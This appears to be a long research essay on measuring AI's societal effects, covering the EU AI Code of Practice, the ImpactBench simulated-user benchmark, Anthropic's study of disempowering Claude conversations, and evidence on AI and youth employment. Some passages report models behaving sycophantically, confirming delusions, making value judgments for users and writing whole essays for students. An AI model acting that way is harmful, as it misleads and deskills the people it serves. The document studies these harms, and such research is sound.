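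Once a list of risks exists, though, it can influence what other people examine. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) published a joint letter in which civil society groups objected that outside assessors would be limited to the risks that developers had identified. If a developer decided that dependence wasn't a systemic risk, an assessor working under the Code would have little reason to examine it.

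The Code may come to cover more than tests before release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office explained to signatories in July 2026 how studying a model's use after deployment can help with assessing systemic risks. Such data could reveal heavy emotional use or large numbers of machine-written court filings, but only if someone decided to look for them.

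### Do the efforts compete inside AI companies?

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewards for measurable work can't draw anyone away from the other tasks. AI companies do something similar when they set up separate teams for research on society. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude for work, and OpenAI has published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. These projects show that measured safety tests haven't driven out all other work, but not how much more of it there would be without the tests.

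The two kinds of work can also share tools. OpenAI estimated distress by analysing live conversations, and it used past conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. A company that already has software to sample conversations and protect users' privacy can study dependence more easily. For this kind of research, *γ* may well be negative.

Measurable statistics are more likely to crowd out attention to structural risks in the weeks before a release. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks, or about 60 business days, after the release of Fable 5, so one such evaluation could fill a third of that time. Separate teams can work at the same time, but the managers who approve a release have to read all of their results. The sycophancy episode showed that even with separate teams,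 managers may not act on what the research team finds.

Regulators have limited time too. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development. An office that has to check every signatory's reports on four compulsory risks may have few people left to study anything else. But if those four risks had not been compulsory, governments might have given the office fewer staff.

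Researchers could test the claim by comparing how much developers published about mental health or concentration of power before and after some of them signed the Code. They could use difference-in-differences, as the Facebook college study did. If the average fell from 10 pages per model to 6 among signatories and from 10 to 9 among the others, the estimated effect of signing would be a drop of 3 pages. The evidence would be weak, because page counts are a poor measure of attention, few developers make such models, and those that refuse to sign may differ from the rest in many ways.

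A large developer could run a better experiment on itself, modelled on the secret inspections in the Chinese factories. It could randomly give some of its review teams a target for the harmless response rate and the others none. It would then ask all the teams to review a test version with a problem that no score covers, such as a tendency to discourage people from doing things for themselves, and count how many teams reported it. If 12 of 20 teams without a target reported the problem, compared with 4 of 20 teams with one, the target would very probably have crowded out attention. If about as many teams reported it in each group, the company would have some reason to think that its statistics were not crowding out attention.

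## Can system-level outcomes be measured?

Developers may also neglect structural risks because nobody knows how to measure them. The Center for Humane Technology, which spent years working on the risks of social media, writes that we lack "a rigorous, credible way of evaluating what AI does to us". A stronger claim is that no such method is possible, because effects on a whole population are too diffuse. To test that claim, it helps to separate an outcome from AI's effect on it:

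*effect of AI = outcome with AI − outcome without AI*

Institutions already measure many system-level outcomes. Schools test how well pupils write, courts record how long cases take, and statistics offices count jobs. It is harder to know what the outcomes would have been without AI, because nobody can observe that once everyone has the system. Researchers have to estimate it from similar people, places or periods.

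### Simulated users

The quickest methods involve no human users. One is ImpactBench, a public benchmark that the MIT Media Lab and several universities launched in October 2026, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). It scores behaviours that seem likely to help or harm people, such as prompting a student to reason or making value judgments on a user's behalf.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues drew 809 such behaviours from 26 benchmarks for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. A model should show 460 of them and avoid the other 349. Each behaviour has three test situations, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. That gives six conversations per behaviour with each of ten models, or 48,540 conversations in total.

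Another AI model plays the user, with a hidden aim that pushes the tested model towards failure. It raises certain points at fixed turns so that every model faces the same critical moments. A judge model then reads the whole conversation. The ten models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided the harmful ones only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations.

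In one ImpactBench conversation, a model first asked a simulated student for ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. The benchmark can detect this behaviour, which a refusal test would miss, but not whether it makes students dependent, because a simulated student has no writing skill to lose. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cautions that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure effects on users.

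The tests are also deliberately hard, so models might do better with ordinary students. Experts judged that 70.9% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Whether a behaviour is harmful can also depend on the person, since writing a whole essay for a busy manager may save them an evening but doing the same for a 15-year-old may set back their learning. An outside panel's majority view matched the judge model's in 83.3% of cases, but on some behaviours the panel's members agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

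A school system could find out whether the scores predict how much pupils learn. It could give some classes a model that scores well on learning and others a model that scores badly, then test all the pupils without AI a year later.

### Real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this happened, so they mainly rated the *potential* for it, from none to severe.

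In the sample, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. An overall average would also hide large differences between subjects. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

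The team also found more direct signs of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so.

Users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values. User ratings may therefore help a developer find harms that people notice, but they can be misleading about harms that people don't notice.

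Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude to write one difficult message went on to ask for help with every message. Their definition of disempowerment also leaves out most loss of skill. For example, it doesn't count people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. A student who could no longer plan an essay would count only if this stopped them from seeing the world accurately or living by their values.

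The team also found that, among conversations users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It is unclear why, but a change in the mix of rated conversations could produce such a trend. Suppose users rate 100 conversations with bad code and 10 with bad personal advice. If better models cut the bad code conversations to 40, the share with bad advice rises from 9% to 20%, even though there are still 10 of them.

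Even a perfect count of harmful conversations wouldn't measure AI's effect, because it wouldn't show how much of the harm would have happened without AI. For example, some of the people who asked Claude whether their partner was a narcissist would otherwise have asked a friend who was just as confident.

### What people use AI for

Developers also publish studies of ordinary use. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about tasks that belong to a particular occupation, the share was 43.5%. This could be an early sign that companies are changing how they divide work. But when an accountant asks for marketing copy, the message would look the same whether the accountant is replacing a marketer or writing something that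 nobody would have written before.

*Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares 207,049 research sessions that Anthropic analyzed with an estimate of how researchers spend their time. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The comparison suggests where scientists find Claude useful, but not whether their science improves.

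AI use is also changing quickly. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to the company's large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier. A researcher who measured someone's use in spring and their skills in winter would have a poor record of what that person used in between.

### Exposure without use

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI much as epidemiologists study air pollution. They distinguish *personal exposure*, a person's own use of AI, from *ambient exposure*, which reaches users and non-users alike through institutions and other people. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked other patients ahead of them.

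Personal exposure suits a cohort study, in which researchers follow people over time and compare those with more and less exposure. Parikh and colleagues outline a study of 13- to 17-year-olds with no history of depression. It would use questionnaires and app logs to record their chatbot use for a year, and count new depressive episodes. If 10% of light users and 12% of heavy users became depressed, a study with about 3,800 teenagers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cost would be manageable, but teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

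A cohort study that compares AI users with non-users can miss ambient exposure entirely, because both groups may suffer equally when employers stop reading cover letters. To measure it, researchers need to compare whole places or periods with different amounts of AI.

Parikh and colleagues offer a research plan but don't estimate any effect. They know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. They acknowledge that the comparison with pollution could make AI seem harmful by definition. Moderate use might help people while heavy use harms them, and a study that assumed a straight-line relationship could average the benefit and the harm and find no effect.

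Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, uses the term for a method that stays much closer to individual conversations. An AI judge would score the AI advice given to professionals such as doctors and lenders on how well it fits their institution's policies and the available evidence. Researchers could later check whether low scores are associated with bad outcomes. Tempest-Walters points out that researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after laboratories standardized their tests. The link between these scores and outcomes hasn't yet been tested, and the method wouldn't detect harm to people outside the recorded cases.

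### When access starts or stops

A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied one at a company that gave an AI assistant to some customer-support agents earlier than others. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, and helped less experienced agents most. During outages, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. The assistant used a model that is now very old, and the study measured agents' work but not how many people the company would hire in future.

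Bans can affect a whole country, but people get round them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass such blocks rose. The ban therefore showed the effect of a sudden interruption, but little about what Italy would be like without ChatGPT.

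Taking AI away from people who have adapted to it doesn't show how they would have done if they had never had it. Suppose a student would score 70 on an essay if AI had never existed, but after two years of using a model scores 80 with it and 60 without it. AI has raised the student's score by 10 points, but an outage on the day of the essay would lower it by 20, because the student has also lost 10 points' worth of skill. A researcher studying the outage might therefore conclude that AI had raised the score by 20 points.

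Age limits make another comparison possible. In November 2025, the companion chatbot company Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Researchers could compare the well-being of users just under 18 with that of users just over 18. But other things also change when people turn 18, and many of the younger users may have moved to another chatbot.

### Randomizing whole schools

Randomly assigning whole schools to have an AI tutor or not would avoid most of these problems. It would also capture effects within a school, such as teachers no longer setting essays. But the trial would need more pupils, and so cost more, because pupils at the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods, which makes their results correlated.

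The correction is the same as for test prompts from a shared template. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26. A trial with 200 such schools would include 100,000 pupils but carry only as much information as about 3,900 independent ones. The smallest effect that it would have an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is roughly:

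*smallest detectable effect = 5.6 ÷ √(equivalent number of independent pupils)*

| Schools | Pupils tested per school | Total pupils tested | Equivalent independent pupils | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 3,900 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 2,900 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 5,800 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 14,500 | 0.05 |

A trial with 200 schools could only just detect an effect as large as Facebook's on college students' mental health, which was 0.085 standard deviations. Testing more pupils at each school hardly helps, because the results of pupils at the same school are correlated. Even with unlimited pupils, 200 schools could never provide more information than 4,000 independent pupils. Recruiting more schools and testing a sample of pupils at each is much better. Researchers can also reduce the correlation by adjusting for pupils'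 earlier test results.

Pupils' use of AI at home is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 90% of pupils use AI for schoolwork in schools with the tutor, and 70% do in schools without it. The trial then changes whether AI is used for only one pupil in five. If AI affects only the pupils who use it, the 200-school trial would detect an effect on those pupils only if it was at least 0.45 standard deviations, and few school programmes have effects that large. Such a trial would have been far more informative in 2022, when fewer pupils used AI at home.

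Randomizing whole regions would also capture effects on local employers and courts. But a country might have only 20 regions, so one factory closure could distort the comparison.

### Is AI reducing white-collar employment?

It is hard to attribute an outcome to AI even when governments have measured that outcome carefully for decades, as they have with employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

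They compared occupations within the same firm to allow for anything that affected the whole company, such as a fall in its sales. This doesn't rule out every explanation other than AI. When interest rates rise, for example, a firm might cancel a new software project but keep its warehouse running, leaving fewer jobs for young programmers even without AI.

More recent figures also suggest a problem for young people. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

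Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the researchers consider AI a possible cause.

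The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. In an economy with 50 million white-collar jobs, assuming that the old trend was 0.1 percentage points a year higher adds about 350,000 missing jobs over seven years. The decline is also hard to attribute to AI alone, because it began a month after the release of GPT-4, when few firms could have reorganized around it. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies had hired unusually fast during the pandemic.

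Other studies find little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The study could rule out average effects larger than 1%, but its data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of executives said that AI had had no impact on employment.

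These results conflict less than they seem. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, whereas the American evidence mostly concerns people trying to get one. If young workers in exposed jobs were 2% of a workforce, a 13% fall in their number would reduce total employment by only 0.26%, even if none of them found other work. If one company in ten cut a tenth of its white-collar jobs because of AI, nine executives in ten could truthfully report no effect while white-collar employment fell by 1%.

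Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI also can't show how total employment changes. Suppose AI removes the jobs of 100 young programmers, and all 100 programmers find work in shops. Exposed jobs fall by 100 and other jobs rise by 100, so the comparison shows a gap of 200 although total employment hasn't changed. If the programmers instead take shop jobs that 100 other people would have had, exposed jobs fall by 100 and other jobs stay the same. The gap is only 100, even though 100 more people are out of work. This is another case of interference, which a larger dataset wouldn't remove.

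Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents has grown. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. If a company went from hiring 30 juniors among 100 recruits to 60 among 300, their share would fall from 30% to 20% while their number doubled. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer, although Wilmers and colleagues think it may show where others are heading.

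On balance, there is fairly strong evidence that young people in occupations exposed to AI are finding it harder to get work. AI is plausibly part of the reason, but nobody can yet say how large a part. A better test would compare when AI became able to do particular tasks with when firms stopped hiring people to do them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) provides some of the data needed for this test. It covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and researchers can match its figures to other economic statistics. But the figures cover consumers' use of ChatGPT, and hiring decisions depend more on how employers use it.

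### What outsiders would need

Developers hold much of the missing evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that these companies often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves. In the spring of 2026, it let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The contracts allowed the groups to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

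The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, but this doesn't show how carefully they checked the results.

The outside groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the groups saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Claude's answers were sensitive to how the questions were worded, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but a privacy review before each new dataset made this impractical for the outside groups. They tried out their questions on a public collection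 of chats instead, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories with real Claude traffic.

Even accurate percentages of conversations can't show what happens to a person or an institution. To measure those effects, researchers would need to follow the same accounts over months and, with consent, link them to outcomes such as exam results or sick leave. They would also need to know when each model, system prompt and safeguard changed, and for whom, because these changes are natural experiments that only the developer can see. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require data sharing and independent audits, because AI companies otherwise control the data needed to study their own products.

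Developers' A/B tests already give them comparable groups of users, but the companies usually compare ratings and usage. Suppose a company with one million student users gave half of them a version that made them attempt each step themselves, and 2% of each group agreed to share their exam results. With those 20,000 students, the study could detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. That is less than half the smallest effect that the trial with 200 schools could detect, and the study would cost a small fraction as much. The company would have to ask for consent before assigning the versions, so that the version couldn't influence who agreed. The study would still miss any effect that students had on one another or on their teachers, and measuring those effects would require randomizing schools.
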